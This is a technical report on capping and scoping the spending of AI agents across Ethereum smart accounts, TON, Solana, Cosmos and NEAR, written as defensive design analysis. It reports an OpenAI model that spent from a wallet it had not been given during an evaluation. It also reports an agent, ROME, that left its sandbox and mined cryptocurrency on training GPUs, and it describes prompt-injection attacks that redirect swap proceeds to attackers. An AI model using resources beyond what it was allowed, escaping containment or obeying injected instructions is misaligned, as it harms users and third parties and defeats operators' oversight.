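The user sets only *c*₁, the cap on their own account. An ordinary account has no cap, so an agent that holds its key can spend the entire balance. If the user's smart account holds 12,000 USDC with a cap of 100 a day, and the agent finds the key to an ordinary account with 5,000 USDC, it can spend 5,100 USDC that day. If the user lowers the cap to zero, the agent can still spend 5,000. OpenAI supplied no funded wallet, which in effect set *c*₁ to zero, but the model spent from a wallet it had not been given.

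The user can revoke the agent's session key, but that doesn't disable a key to somebody else's account either. That account's owner could only try to move the remaining tokens before anyone else who knew the phrase did. A key that an agent finds for an Ethereum address also controls the same address on Arbitrum.

An agent can also take computing power, which no wallet holds. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME gained access to graphics processors meant for its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computations to earn new coins. Its developers wrote that the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction" and outside the intended sandbox, the closed environment set up for running it.

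Wallet rules would do less to stop what ROME did than what the OpenAI model did. The OpenAI model had to send a transaction from an account, and an account with stricter rules could have rejected it. Mining uses the electricity and computing time of whoever runs the machines, so a limit on spending from a wallet does not restrict it. The motives may also differ, since the OpenAI model needed fees for its assigned task, while nobody had given ROME a task that called for mining. In both cases, the agent's environment gave it access to something its operators had not meant it to use.

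### What would have contained the model

OpenAI's main remedy is to block access to the live internet during training and evaluation. Forlini quotes the company as saying that it has done so, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic. According to Protos, the monitoring should alert security staff if a model gets online anyway.

A working block on internet access would have prevented this payment. The model could still have computed keys offline, but it could not have checked balances or sent a transaction. It also could not have finished the task as written unless OpenAI had supplied a private copy of Sepolia inside the test environment. That limitation is acceptable in a test, but a deployed agent that trades for a customer has to be online, so its operator needs a narrower restriction.

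A list of permitted websites is too coarse for this. To send any transaction, the agent has to reach a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and passes transactions on. An ordinary node accepts a validly signed transaction from any account, so an agent that can use a node to spend the user's money can also use it to spend a stranger's. The operator could instead put a gateway between the agent and the node. The gateway would work out the sender's address from the signature and forward the transaction only if that address belonged to the user. It would have to be the agent's only outside connection, because a signed transaction is a short piece of data that the agent could otherwise submit through another site.

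Keeping the user's key with a signer outside the agent's environment protects that key, but the agent can still sign with a different key, because any computer can calculate a signature. The two measures complement each other because the signer enforces the limits on the user's account and the gateway blocks everything the signer did not sign.

Monitoring is a guardrail only if it can stop an action in time. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a person alerted when the payment goes out will usually be too late. A monitor could have paused the model earlier, when it was looking up 362 unfamiliar addresses, which updating a trading app doesn't require. Such a monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but that does less harm than an irreversible payment.

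The easiest precaution would have been to give the model a small amount of Sepolia ether, so that it had no need to look for another account. This would not have been a guardrail, because the model could still have used one.

### How much of this a blockchain standard can require

Ethereum's validators check a transaction's signature, the balance and the protocol's other rules. An ordinary transaction does not prove whether a person or an agent composed it, or what else the agent's computer can connect to. Validators therefore could not follow a standard that required them to reject payments from agents that run without a gateway.

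A standard for smart accounts can do more, by letting an account require a second signature from a service that checks a policy, or an attestation that the agent is running inside an approved program. The attestation would have to cover the software that controls the network connection, because an approved agent with an open connection could still do what OpenAI's model did. Under such rules, an agent must be contained to use the accounts that adopt them. But the stranger's account accepted a signature from a public key, and an agent looking for money would pick an account like that over one with stricter rules.

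Requiring the proof from every account would close this gap but place a heavy burden on people. They would have to supply it for their own payments, because an agent with an ordinary key can pose as a person.

Network restrictions, logs and monitoring are therefore up to the agent's operator. Tyson, writing about ROME for Tom's Hardware, similarly concludes that agents need stricter containment, limits on their tools, and checks on what they are authorized to do. A standard for operators could specify these measures, and an outside auditor could test them, but no blockchain would enforce them. Their advantage over limits in a smart account is that a gateway that forwards only the user's own transactions can cover Ethereum, Solana and any other chain the agent uses. The operator has to add support for each chain's transaction format, but the check on the sender does not depend on a cross-chain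 message.

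## Delegated permissions in Ethereum smart accounts

A gateway or a log protects users only if the agent's operator installs it. A smart account lets users set their own limits, which still apply to their money if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

Suppose the user with 12,000 USDC on Ethereum wants an agent to buy ether in small amounts. The agent may swap up to 100 USDC a day on one named exchange for seven days. It buys wrapped ether, a token that anyone can exchange one for one for ether. Four Ethereum specifications cover parts of this permission, from the request to the revocation:

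| Specification | What it contributes | Status | Names a developer meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 | Accounts that run their own checks | Final since about June 2026 | `validateUserOp`, `handleOps` |
| EIP-7702 | A way for ordinary accounts to adopt such code | Final | "set code" transaction, type 4 |
| ERC-7715 | How an application asks a wallet for a permission | Draft in April 2026 | `wallet_requestExecutionPermissions`, `wallet_revokeExecutionPermission` |
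| ERC-7710 | How an agent uses a permission | Draft in April 2026 | `redeemDelegations` |

EIP-7702 has a different prefix because it changed Ethereum's protocol, whereas an ERC only sets conventions for applications. ERC-4337 dates from 2021. Xia and colleagues listed it as in Review, but *ERC-4337 reaches Final* (Alexandra, 2026) reports that Yoav Weiss, a co-author of the standard, has since changed its status to Final, after a last call that ended on 26 May. The two drafts, *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) and *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), date from May 2024.

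### Accounts that run their own checks

Under ERC-4337, the holder of a key signs a UserOperation, a request that names the account, the action and the maximum fees. Operators called bundlers collect these requests and submit them in an ordinary transaction to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint first calls `validateUserOp` on each account, and the account checks the signature and pays the fee. It then calls the accounts that accepted their requests, and they carry out the actions.

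Ethereum's *ERC-4337* lets the account's code define what counts as a valid signature. The code can therefore accept the owner's key for any action and a session key only for certain swaps. `validateUserOp` also returns a start and an end time, and the request is valid only between them. An end time of zero means no time limit, so a developer who forgets to set it creates a permission that never expires.

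Users also have to trust the EntryPoint's code, which their accounts share with many others. *Improving UserOperation Execution Safety in EntryPoint v0.9* describes a high-severity flaw that let attackers run other people's UserOperations inside a call the attackers controlled. Version 0.9 fixes the flaw by accepting bundles only when an ordinary account submits them directly. The flaw had limited practical effect because few people used the public queue for UserOperations at the time.

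Xia and colleagues cite a measurement that creating a new smart account costs 381,489 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That is about 18 times the cost of a simple transfer. The user then has to move everything to the new address. EIP-7702 avoids both problems. The owner signs an authorization that names a contract, and Ethereum writes a pointer to that contract into the owner's existing account. From then on, calls to the account run the contract's code. The authorization costs 25,000 gas on top of the transaction, and Ethereum refunds half of that if the account already exists.

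The account's pointer to the adopted code stays until the owner replaces or clears it. Buterin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) warn in *EIP-7702* that this code has unrestricted access to the account and that the protocol cannot limit that access, so any daily cap has to be in the code itself. A person who signs an authorization for hostile code therefore gives that code control of every token in the account, including those that arrive later. Buterin and colleagues conclude that wallet developers should audit the code their wallets offer and never let a website propose an authorization.

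The original private key also keeps full control of the account. Its holder can still send ordinary transactions that bypass the adopted code, so the user has to give the agent a separate session key. Lee (2026), a developer at the wallet company ZeroDev, argues in the retrospective *ERC-4337* that a complete transition would let owners permanently remove the old key.

Lee cites a count from mid-2026 of 1.22 billion UserOperations and 62.9 million accounts that had executed at least one. These figures are weak evidence of demand for limited permissions. On the 26 blockchains in his sample, someone other than the user paid the fees for roughly 90 to 99% of monthly operations over the preceding year, and World Chain alone accounted for about two-thirds of the total. Lee concedes that smart accounts did not become the default in consumer wallets, as he had expected, and he lists fine-grained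 permissions among the features that still lack a convincing product. His assessment is more credible because it goes against his commercial interest.

The count does not separate accounts that adopted code under EIP-7702 from other accounts, and it cannot show how many of them adopted a thief's code. Xia and colleagues cite a security analysis by Qi and colleagues, which found that EIP-7702 and ERC-4337 together allow attacks that neither allows alone.

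### Asking for the permission

The agent's application first calls `wallet_getSupportedExecutionPermissions` to learn which kinds of permission the wallet offers, then sends its request through `wallet_requestExecutionPermissions`. MetaMask's older documentation page *ERC-7710* uses the name `wallet_grantPermissions` for the request method, so code copied from an old guide may fail with a current wallet.

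The request specifies the blockchain, the address of the agent's session key, and the permission's type and details. It can also specify the user's account and include rules, such as an expiry time, which in the example would be 604,800 seconds after the start. An application can request permissions on several chains at once, but each permission is separate and has its own running total.

The wallet shows the request to the user, who approves or rejects it. If the application has marked the request as adjustable, the wallet may raise or lower the amount to suit the user, so the application should check what it received. In the draft's example, an application requests an allowance of 500,000,000 units and forbids adjustment, but the wallet grants 65,536 times as much. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a developer who tests against it will not notice a wallet that makes the same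 mistake.

ERC-7715 defines almost no permission types. Isailovic and colleagues leave the rest to further ERCs, and they acknowledge that two wallets could use the same name for different permissions. They also leave enforcement to the wallet. According to the July 2026 text, users still ultimately have to trust their wallet software to be correct.

### Using it

After approval, the wallet returns the address of a Delegation Manager, a contract that checks permissions, and a block of data called the context. To make a swap, the agent calls `redeemDelegations` on that contract with the context and the action to perform. The action consists of a target contract, an amount of ether and the data for the call. If the Delegation Manager finds the permission valid, it calls the user's account, which carries out the action.

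The agent can make this call from an ordinary account or a smart account. Dynamic, a company that sells wallet software to developers, describes an agent with its own smart account that sends the call as an ERC-4337 UserOperation. Its guide also offers an unrestricted delegation, but only for trusted settings "such as agent wallets you control". That advice is risky because controlling the wallet doesn't prevent prompt injection into the agent that uses it.

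Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, as revised by July 2026, allows several Delegation Managers, whereas its April text described a single shared one. Each manager can use its own format for the context, so the standard specifies how an agent uses a permission but not how a wallet records its limits. An agent can use the same function with several wallets, but an auditor has to learn each wallet's format to find out what the agent was allowed to do.

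### What the code reads at each check

MetaMask, a widely used Ethereum wallet, has the most complete published implementation. It attaches conditions called caveats to each delegation, and a small contract called a caveat enforcer tests each condition when the agent uses the permission. One failed test blocks the whole action, according to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*.

For the example permission, the code has to read six things:

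| Item | Where the code finds it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The address that calls the Delegation Manager, and the user's signature on the delegation | The address is the agent's session account and the signature is valid |
| Time | The timestamp of the current block | Less than 604,800 seconds have passed since the start |
| Target contract | The address in the agent's action | It is the named exchange |
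| Function | The first four bytes of the call data | They identify the exchange's swap function |
| Amount | A number further along in the call data | It is positive and no more than 100 USDC |
| Remaining allowance | A running total in the enforcer's storage | Today's total plus this amount is no more than 100 USDC |

If the permission starts at time *t*₀, then a swap at time *t* falls on day

*d* = ⌊(*t* − *t*₀) / 86,400⌋

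where the brackets mean rounding down and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The last test is *s*(*d*) + *a* ≤ 100, where *s*(*d*) is the amount already swapped on day *d* and *a* is the new amount. Suppose the user grants the permission on Monday at noon, and by Wednesday at 15:00 the agent has swapped 60 USDC since noon that day. A swap of 40 USDC passes and a swap of 45 fails.

MetaMask has caveats that restrict which contracts and functions can be called, and another that limits token transfers in each period. But a user may not be able to grant this exact permission through the wallet's ordinary request screen. MetaMask's *Supported Advanced Permissions* lists periodic limits and streams for ether and ERC-20 tokens (the usual kind on Ethereum, including USDC), available from version 13.23.0 of the production wallet. The periodic type in MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*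 takes a token, an amount, a period and a start time, none of which specifies an exchange.

With such a permission, the agent would transfer up to 100 USDC a day to its own session account and swap from there. The user still cannot lose more than 700 USDC over the week, but the agent could use a different exchange or not swap at all. To restrict the agent to swaps on the named exchange, a developer has to build a custom delegation. The periodic caveat covers transfers, but in a typical swap the account calls the exchange and the exchange withdraws the tokens. The developer would therefore probably also need a new enforcer that reads the amount from the swap call or compares the USDC balance before and after it.

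Other wallets are adopting the same interface. TokenPocket offers it explicitly for AI agents, as described in *EIP-7715 Account with permissions*. Its instructions in *Execute transactions with permissions* require the session key's address and the blockchain to match the grant.

An application can read a delegation's state from the enforcer contracts, as MetaMask's *Caveat Enforcer Client reference* explains. But the user signs the delegation off-chain and hands it to the agent, so it need not appear on the public ledger before the agent first uses it. An auditor who searches only the ledger could miss a large permission that an agent holds but has not yet used.

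### Ending it

The simplest way to end the permission is to let it expire. Once the block's timestamp passes the seven-day limit, every attempt to use the permission fails, and no one has to send a transaction to revoke it.

Revocation is less certain under ERC-7715. An application calls `wallet_revokeExecutionPermission`, and the wallet returns an empty response to indicate success, but the draft does not define success. If the wallet only deletes its own copy of the delegation, the agent still holds a signed copy that the Delegation Manager will accept. To revoke the permission reliably, the wallet has to record the revocation on the blockchain.

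ERC-7710 does not define a revocation function, so each Delegation Manager needs its own. MetaMask's has one, but a service that cancels permissions in an emergency would need separate code for every implementation.

A user who adopted the account code through EIP-7702 could also clear that code to stop every delegation that depends on it. This is useful in an emergency, but an unexpired delegation might work again if the user later adopts the same code. Neither revoking a delegation nor clearing the code cancels a token approval, because another contract stores the approval.

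### Where a correct check still loses money

A cap on one asset protects the others only if the permission also blocks calls that move them. Suppose the user also holds 1 ether and caps the agent at 0.05 ether a day, and the code enforces this by reading the ether amount in each action. A transfer of 12,000 USDC is a call to the USDC contract with an ether amount of zero, so it passes the check and all the USDC leaves the account. The example's restriction to one exchange and one function would block this transfer.

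A hijacked agent can spend 200 USDC within seconds by swapping 100 just before the daily limit resets and another 100 just after. According to MetaMask's *Caveats reference*, the periodic limit resets each period and any unused allowance lapses. The most the agent can spend in the week is still 700 USDC if the periods begin when the permission does, which is MetaMask's default. If a developer instead starts each period at midnight and the permission runs from noon to noon, the seven days overlap eight periods and the maximum rises to 800 USDC.

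An allowance that refills gradually reduces the jump. If it refills at *r* USDC a day and can never exceed *C*, the agent can spend at most

*C* + *r* × *d*

over *d* days. With both set to 100, it can spend about 100.14 USDC in two minutes but still 200 in 24 hours. Setting both to 50 keeps every 24-hour period within 100 USDC, but the agent can then never swap more than 50 at once. An account could also add up all swaps from the previous 24 hours, at the cost of storing each one. For 100 USDC this is hardly worth the trouble. A company that lets an agent trade $1 million a day should plan for a loss of $2 million before anyone reacts, or set the cap at half that.

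A permitted swap can also take place at a terrible price. Suppose ether trades at 2,000 USDC, so 100 USDC should buy 0.05 ether. The named exchange also hosts a tiny pool with 50 USDC and 0.025 ether, which quotes the same price for very small trades. If the pool keeps the product of its two balances constant, the agent receives

0.025 × 100 / (50 + 100) = 0.0167 ether

which is worth about 33 USDC. The remaining 67 go to whoever owns the pool. An attacker who restores the pool every day and steers the agent to it can collect about 467 of the week's 700 USDC. The key, time, exchange, function and amount are correct every time.

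Many swap functions also let the caller choose who receives the purchased tokens. *Valid Signature, Wrong Intent* (Antoine, 2026) describes a case in which a prompt injection makes the agent call a permitted swap function and send the proceeds to the attacker, so the user loses all 100 USDC. To prevent this, the account also has to check the recipient or confirm that the user's balance has increased.

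### Token approvals and the FXRP loss

The exchange in the example can withdraw the user's USDC only after the user's account approves a stated amount. The exchange then withdraws the USDC by calling the USDC contract directly, so the user's account does not check the withdrawal.

Applications often ask for an unlimited approval so that the user doesn't have to approve every trade. Suppose the agent grants one on the first day, swaps 700 USDC over the week, and loses its permission on schedule. Three weeks later, an attacker finds a flaw in the exchange that lets anyone trigger withdrawals. The attacker can take the remaining 11,300 USDC because the approval is still in force after the session key has expired.

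An approval for exactly 700 USDC would have been used up by the end of the week. Approving only the amount of each swap, in the same batch as the swap, is even safer. The July text of ERC-7710 supports this, because it requires a batch of actions to succeed or fail as a whole. The batch can end by resetting the approval to zero, in case the exchange withdrew less than expected.

A user of Flare, another blockchain with smart contracts, lost about $2.1 million, by his own estimate, after signing one approval. On 12 June 2026, the user, who calls himself Alex, lost 1,904,513 FXRP, a token that represents the cryptocurrency XRP on Flare. According to Exame (2026), he had asked ChatGPT, in Russian, where to exchange sFLR, a token for staked Flare currency, for the wrapped version of that currency. The answer linked to sceptre.network, a copy of the real service at sceptre.fi. Alex connected his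 wallet there and signed an unlimited approval, and by his account the attacker's contract withdrew the tokens seconds later.

ChatGPT had no access to the wallet, so this was not a theft by an AI agent. The ledger shows the withdrawal, but the evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is Alex's account. The fake site did not target him in particular. Exame reports that the receiving wallet had been active since 23 April, 50 days before the withdrawal, and had taken in at least four different Flare tokens. An investigator known as VAL estimated that the scheme took in more than $2.2 million in total, which would make Alex by far the largest victim.

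Alex wanted to exchange sFLR, but the attacker took FXRP. Each approval applies to only one token, so Alex must have signed one for FXRP, which wasn't part of his trade. A wallet that checked the approval against his intended trade could have caught the mismatch. A smart account could have rejected any unlimited approval to a contract that wasn't on a list he had chosen in advance.

The same link could have misled an agent searching for an exchange. If the user had fixed the exchange's address when granting the permission, the account would have rejected a call to the attacker's contract. This works only if the user got the address from a reliable source, since a fake site can supply a fake address.

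### Capability and intent

Antoine, who writes for the blockchain explorer company Ethernal, concludes from cases like the bad swap that a session key specifies what an agent can do but not why the user wanted it done or under what conditions. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether somebody authorized an account and whether each step stayed within that person's mandate.

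The distinction is sound, but Antoine understates what a permission can express. He claims that session keys cannot require one step to succeed before the next, or a price to be above some level. That is true of the simple session key he describes, which holds a list of contracts, a list of functions, a spending limit and an expiry date. But a smart account can run much more elaborate checks. It can carry out several steps as one batch, so that a failed step cancels the others, and its code can read a price from another contract. Conditions across steps that happen on different days are harder to enforce, because the account has to store a record of what happened earlier.

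If a user gives two agents separate keys, each with a limit of 100 USDC a day, the agents can spend 200 USDC a day between them. To cap their combined spending at 100 USDC a day, both limits have to draw on one running total. The same applies when an agent hires other agents.

Part of the user's intent can be expressed as a test of the result. Xia and colleagues describe an intent as a set of constraints,

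*c* : *S* → {true, false}

each of which takes the state of the blockchain after a transaction and returns whether it is acceptable. An ordinary permission check looks at the proposed action. A constraint looks at what the action did, and the chain undoes the whole transaction if the constraint fails. For a 100 USDC swap, suitable constraints would be that:

- the user's USDC balance has fallen by no more than 100;
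- the user's wrapped ether balance has risen by at least 0.0495, which is 1% below the market rate;
- the exchange has no remaining approval to withdraw USDC.

MetaMask's `erc20BalanceChange` caveat can already enforce the wrapped ether test. It would block both the swap in the tiny pool and the swap that pays the attacker. But a fixed minimum soon becomes outdated. If ether rises from 2,000 to 2,200 USDC, 100 USDC buys only 0.0455 ether at a fair price, so every swap fails. If ether falls to 1,600 USDC, 100 USDC buys 0.0625 ether at a fair price, and an attacker can take 0.013 ether, or about 21 USDC, while the swap still meets the minimum. The account could calculate the minimum from a current price feed instead, but then the user has to trust the feed.

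Ethereum's July text of ERC-7710 tells applications to simulate every transaction before sending it, mainly to check that the permission still works. A simulation can also reveal a bad price, and Alqithami recommends running one before any irreversible step. For simulation to serve as a guardrail, something other than the agent has to run it and be able to block the transaction, because a hijacked agent can skip it. Even then, the price may change before the real transaction goes through. A simulation that reports only balance changes would also have missed the danger in Alex's case, because the approval itself moved no tokens.

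Users can also require their own approval above a threshold. If the threshold applies to each swap, an agent can avoid it by splitting the amount. With a threshold of 20 USDC, for example, five swaps of 20 use up the whole daily limit without the owner's approval. The threshold should apply to the running total instead. If the account requires the owner's signature once the agent has swapped 300 USDC, the most that can be lost without approval is 300 USDC rather than 700, and the owner has to step in only once during the week. The account's code, not the agent, has to enforce this requirement.

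Human approval is the only one of these measures that can account for reasons nobody wrote into the permission, such as a user's decision that morning to stop buying ether. But its usefulness depends on whether the person understands the request. Alex approved the transaction that cost him $2.1 million. Owners are more likely to understand an approval if, before they sign, the wallet shows which token it covers, who will be able to withdraw that token, and that the amount has no upper limit.

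## The same permission on TON, Solana, Cosmos and NEAR

A wallet can usefully show its owner only the limits that something enforces, and outside Ethereum the available limits look quite different. Suppose a user wants an agent to pay one data provider up to 100 units of a dollar stablecoin a day for seven days. This policy allows a payment of amount *a* to recipient *r* at time *t* only if

*r* = provider, *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₀ + 604,800, and *s*(*d*) + *a* ≤ 100

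where *t*₀ is the starting time in seconds and *s*(*d*) is what the agent has already paid that day. The agent can therefore spend at most 700 in the week. TON, Solana, Cosmos and NEAR all let a user give an agent restricted access to an account or its funds, but none of them enforces all three conditions with its built-in tools alone.

### A separate wallet on TON

TON is a blockchain closely linked to the messaging service Telegram. In April 2026, TON Tech, which develops infrastructure for TON, announced Agentic Wallets. The user funds a separate wallet for each agent. The agent can spend from that wallet without asking the user, but has no access to the user's main wallet.

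TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a setup in which the agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The user then deploys the new wallet, a smart contract, from their main wallet and registers the agent's public key in it as the operator key. The contract becomes active only if the address recorded as its owner ordered the deployment, so a stranger cannot set up a working agent wallet in somebody else's name. The owner can later withdraw the funds, replace the operator key, or shut the agent out by setting the key to zero.

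TON's documentation describes no setting for a spending limit on agentic wallets, although two press reports mention one. It states that the agent has complete control of the wallet's balance, and it lists dashboard functions for creating, watching, funding and revoking wallets. The Defiant's *Developers of Telegram's Crypto Wallet Launch Agentic Wallets* says that users "set a spending budget", and Blockport's *TON launches self-custodial agent wallets for AI finance* says that they can set a spending limit. The Defiant was working from a press release, so the documentation is the better source, and the "budget" is probably just the deposit.

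If the user deposits 700 at the start, a hijacked agent can send all of it to anyone within minutes. The user can instead top up the wallet every day, but has to bring the balance to 100 rather than add 100. If the agent spends 20 on Monday and the user adds another 100 on Tuesday, the agent has 180 to spend. The arrangement continues after seven days unless the user revokes the key or empties the wallet.

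One advantage of a deposit over a permission on the user's main account is that it also limits losses from mistakes nobody thought to forbid. An agent that grants an unlimited token approval from its own wallet exposes only what that wallet holds, now or later. The developers warn that the contracts are unaudited and recommend using them only on a test network, but a flaw in them should put only the deposit at risk, not the main wallet.

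### Delegates on Solana, and the program built on top of them

Solana keeps each kind of token a user holds in a separate token account. The owner can approve a delegate, an address that may transfer or destroy tokens from that account up to a stated amount. Solana's *Approve Delegate* explains that a token account can have only one delegate and one approved amount at a time, and that a new approval replaces both.

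Approving the agent for 700 caps its spending for the week, but the agent can spend the whole amount on the first day and send it to anyone. The approval also has no expiry date. The user could approve 100 each morning, and any unused amount would lapse because the new approval replaces the old one. But approving a second agent for the same token account removes the first agent's access.

In June 2026, the Solana Foundation released a shared program that works around the limit of one delegate and adds time limits. Solana Foundation's *Solana Now Has Native Subscriptions & Allowances* (2026) lists spending limits for AI agents among the program's uses. The user approves the Subscription Authority, an address the program controls, as the token account's only delegate. The program keeps a separate record for each agent or merchant and checks every transfer against that record.

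The closest fit for the example is a recurring delegation, described in Solana's *Recurring Delegation*. For a stablecoin with six decimals, the user would set the amount per period to 100,000,000 base units, the period to 86,400 seconds and the expiry to 604,800 seconds after the start. The program rejects any transfer that exceeds the day's remaining allowance, and the user can revoke the delegation at any time. Unused allowances do not carry over, according to *Solana*, a guide by Chainstack, which sells access to blockchain nodes.

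This covers the daily cap and the seven days but not the recipient. The agent names the receiving account for each transfer, and the delegation has no field that restricts the choice. The program's transfer events record who received the money, so the user can find out afterwards.

There are two ways to add the recipient, and both have drawbacks. The user could make the data provider the delegate, but then the provider could collect 100 a day whether or not the agent had bought anything. Or the provider could publish a subscription plan for the user to accept. Solana's *Subscription Plan* shows that a plan can list the permitted destinations and the wallets allowed to collect. If the provider lists itself as the only destination and the agent as a collector, the money can go only to the provider. But this requires the provider's cooperation, and the provider can still collect without the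 agent. The user also can't revoke the permission immediately, because a cancellation takes effect at the end of the billing period unless the provider signs too. With a one-day period, that delay costs the user at most 100.

The user must also trust the program. Helius' *Setting Up Subscriptions and Recurring Payments on Solana* puts the Subscription Authority's approval at about 18.4 quintillion base units, or 18.4 trillion dollars for a six-decimal stablecoin. Helius, a launch partner, considers this safe because the authority can sign only through the program. That is true only while the program's checks are sound and nobody weakens them. Chainstack reports that a multisig, an account that needs several people's signatures, can upgrade the program, so a bad upgrade could expose the user's entire balance of that token rather than just the 100 a day.

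An auditor also has to know which version is running. Chainstack found that the official documentation listed seven token features the program would reject, but the code rejected only one, a hook that runs extra code on each transfer. Solana's *Overview* now describes tokens with that hook as supported. It also notes that the project keeps a list of changes the auditing firm Cantina has not reviewed, so a user who reads "audited" should check that list.

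Exodus, a wallet company, has a separate program for the same purpose. Socket's *@exodus/safeguard-solana* describes how the program gives several AI agents their own limits behind a single delegate. A token account can have only one delegate, and both programs need that position, so installing one disables the other for that account. An ordinary approval through an unrelated application would also disable whichever program is installed.

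### Grants on Cosmos

Cosmos is a family of blockchains built with a common toolkit. The toolkit's authz module lets one account authorize another to send certain kinds of message on its behalf. A grant for payments must include a spending limit and can include a list of allowed recipients. The example grant in the Cosmos documentation also has an expiry date. The user can therefore write most of the policy directly, with a limit of 700, the provider as the only recipient, and an expiry date seven days away.

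The Cosmos grant cannot enforce the daily cap, whatever numbers are chosen. Its spending limit is the number of coins left in the authorization, which falls with each payment and does not reset. If the agent has paid only 60 so far, the grant has 640 left. The policy allows a payment of 100 today if the agent paid the 60 yesterday, but only 40 if it paid the 60 today. The remaining balance is the only record available for the check, so the chain has to accept a payment of 100 in both cases or reject it in both.

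The user can stay within the daily cap by limiting the grant to 100 for the whole week. That grant never allows a payment the policy forbids, but it blocks 600 of the spending the user wanted to allow. Alternatively, the user can sign a new grant of 100 every day, or someone can write an authorization type that stores daily totals.

Cosmos also has a much broader grant that is easy to confuse with this one. A generic authorization covers every message of a given type, and Cosmos' *ADR 030* (2019), a design record, notes that it can allow unlimited payments. Sample documentation on Mintlify suggests this authorization for letting a trading bot execute trades, and its code example applies it to payment messages, which could let the bot send away the granter's whole balance. A wallet that describes both grants as "permission to send tokens" would hide the difference.

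Sending tokens to another blockchain in the Cosmos family uses a different type of message, so the payment grant doesn't cover it. Cosmos' *TransferAuthorization* describes a separate grant for these transfers, with its own limit for each channel between chains. A user who gives the agent both grants at 700 has authorized 1,400 in total. The list of receiving addresses is optional, and an empty list allows every address. If a program accidentally drops the recipient when converting the policy, the resulting grant is still valid and lets the agent pay anyone.

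### Function-call keys on NEAR

An account on NEAR can have many keys with different permissions, and the protocol enforces those permissions. A full-access key controls everything. A function-call key resembles session keys on Ethereum, and NEAR's *Access Keys* lists its three attributes: the one contract it may call, the permitted functions on that contract, and an allowance. The key has no expiry date, so the owner has to delete it.

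The allowance covers only gas fees. A user who sets it to 100, expecting to cap payments, has authorized up to 100 NEAR in fees and no payments. Omitting the allowance removes the limit on fees. Setting it to zero normally gives the key no budget for fees, but if a contract adds the key through one particular function, zero also removes the limit.

The agent cannot use such a key to pay in a stablecoin. NEAR's *NEP 141 Standard* requires exactly 1 yoctoNEAR (10⁻²⁴ NEAR, worth practically nothing) with every token transfer, and a function-call key cannot attach NEAR's own currency to a call. The deposit is meant to show that the order came from a full-access key, because a contract on NEAR has no other way to tell the account's owner from an application that holds a restricted key.

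A full-access key would let the agent make payments, but also delete the account or remove the owner's keys. It is better to put the week's money in a contract with a payment function that checks the recipient, the time and the day's total. The contract attaches the tiny deposit itself, and the agent gets a function-call key for that one function. If the user forgets to restrict the key to that function, the agent can also call the contract's other functions. Any function that raises the limit should therefore require the deposit, which the agent's key cannot supply.

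### What remains of the policy

The table compares the four versions. "Lost" means the agent can pay without that limit unless the user enforces it by hand or somebody writes new code. On NEAR, the agent cannot safely pay until somebody writes the contract.

| Term | TON | Solana | Cosmos | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 in total | Native, as the deposit | Native | Native | New contract |
| 100 a day | Lost | Subscriptions program | Lost | New contract |
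| One recipient | Lost | Subscriptions program, through the provider's plan | Native | New contract |
| Seven days | Lost | Subscriptions program | Native | New contract |
| Early revocation | Native | Native; delayed for a plan | Native | Native |
| Most a hijacked agent can spend on the first day | 700, to anyone | 100, to anyone, with a recurring delegation; 700 with a plain delegate | 700, to the provider only | Nothing in stablecoins with a function-call key; the whole balance with a full-access key |

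The Solana and Cosmos versions protect against different failures. If a prompt injection supplies an attacker's address, the user can lose 100 a day under the recurring delegation on Solana, but nothing under the Cosmos grant unless the attacker is colluding with the provider. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying the same data, Solana stops it at 100, while Cosmos lets it continue to 700. A user who trusts the provider to give refunds might prefer the Cosmos version.

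All four chains record the permission on the ledger before the agent uses it. An auditor can look up a Cosmos grant or a NEAR key in advance, which is not always possible with Ethereum delegations that the user signs off-chain.

### Shared names for chains, accounts and sessions

The Chain Agnostic Improvement Proposals (CAIPs) are conventions for software that works with several blockchains. CAIP-2 defines how to name a chain. Ethereum is `eip155:1`, Polygon is `eip155:137`, and Solana's main network is `solana:` followed by a long identifier. CAIP-10 adds an account address to the chain's name, and CAIP-19 adds an identifier for an asset. IANA (2025), the body that registers internet identifiers, lists `caip` as a provisional scheme for such names.

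These names prevent mistakes. The same address can exist on both Ethereum and Polygon, so a policy that lists only the provider's address doesn't specify which chain the provider expects to be paid on. With CAIP-10, the policy can include both the address and the chain.

CAIP-25 covers wallet sessions, the connections between an application and a wallet. According to WalletConnect's *Namespaces*, the application proposes the chains and methods it wants to use, and the wallet returns what it has approved. One session can include accounts on both Ethereum and Solana, according to MetaMask's *Sessions (CAIP-25)*. The versions in use still differ, and MetaMask implements an older version of the specification, according to its current *Multichain API* page.

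A session is much weaker than a spending permission. The sample request in an older copy of MetaMask's *Multichain API* lists methods such as `eth_sendTransaction`, which lets the application propose a transaction to the wallet, but it doesn't specify an amount or a recipient for any method. A human user normally has to confirm each transaction in the wallet, so the session doesn't need to limit spending. If the wallet approves an agent's requests automatically, nothing in the session limits what the agent can spend.

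### Why common names do not give common meaning

Even if the CAIPs gained a standard field for each part of the policy, a program would still have to convert the fields into each chain's own terms, and the same term can mean different things. On Solana, an "allowance" is the amount of tokens a delegate can spend, while on NEAR it is the amount a key can spend on transaction fees. NEAR's `receiver_id` is the account that gets the money in a token transfer, but in an access key it is the contract that the key may call. A program that put the data provider's address in an access key's `receiver_id` would produce a key that can call the provider's contract but can't pay the provider.

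Even the value zero means different things in different systems. A zero operator key on TON blocks the agent, while a zero end time in an ERC-4337 account means the permission never expires.

A better test of whether two permissions mean the same thing is to put the same payments through both. For the example policy, four attempts would be enough to expose most of the differences:

1. The agent pays the provider 60 at noon on the first day, which should succeed.
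2. It tries to pay another 60 an hour later, which should fail.
3. It tries to pay 10 to a different address, which should fail.
4. It tries to pay the provider 10 on the eighth day, which should fail.

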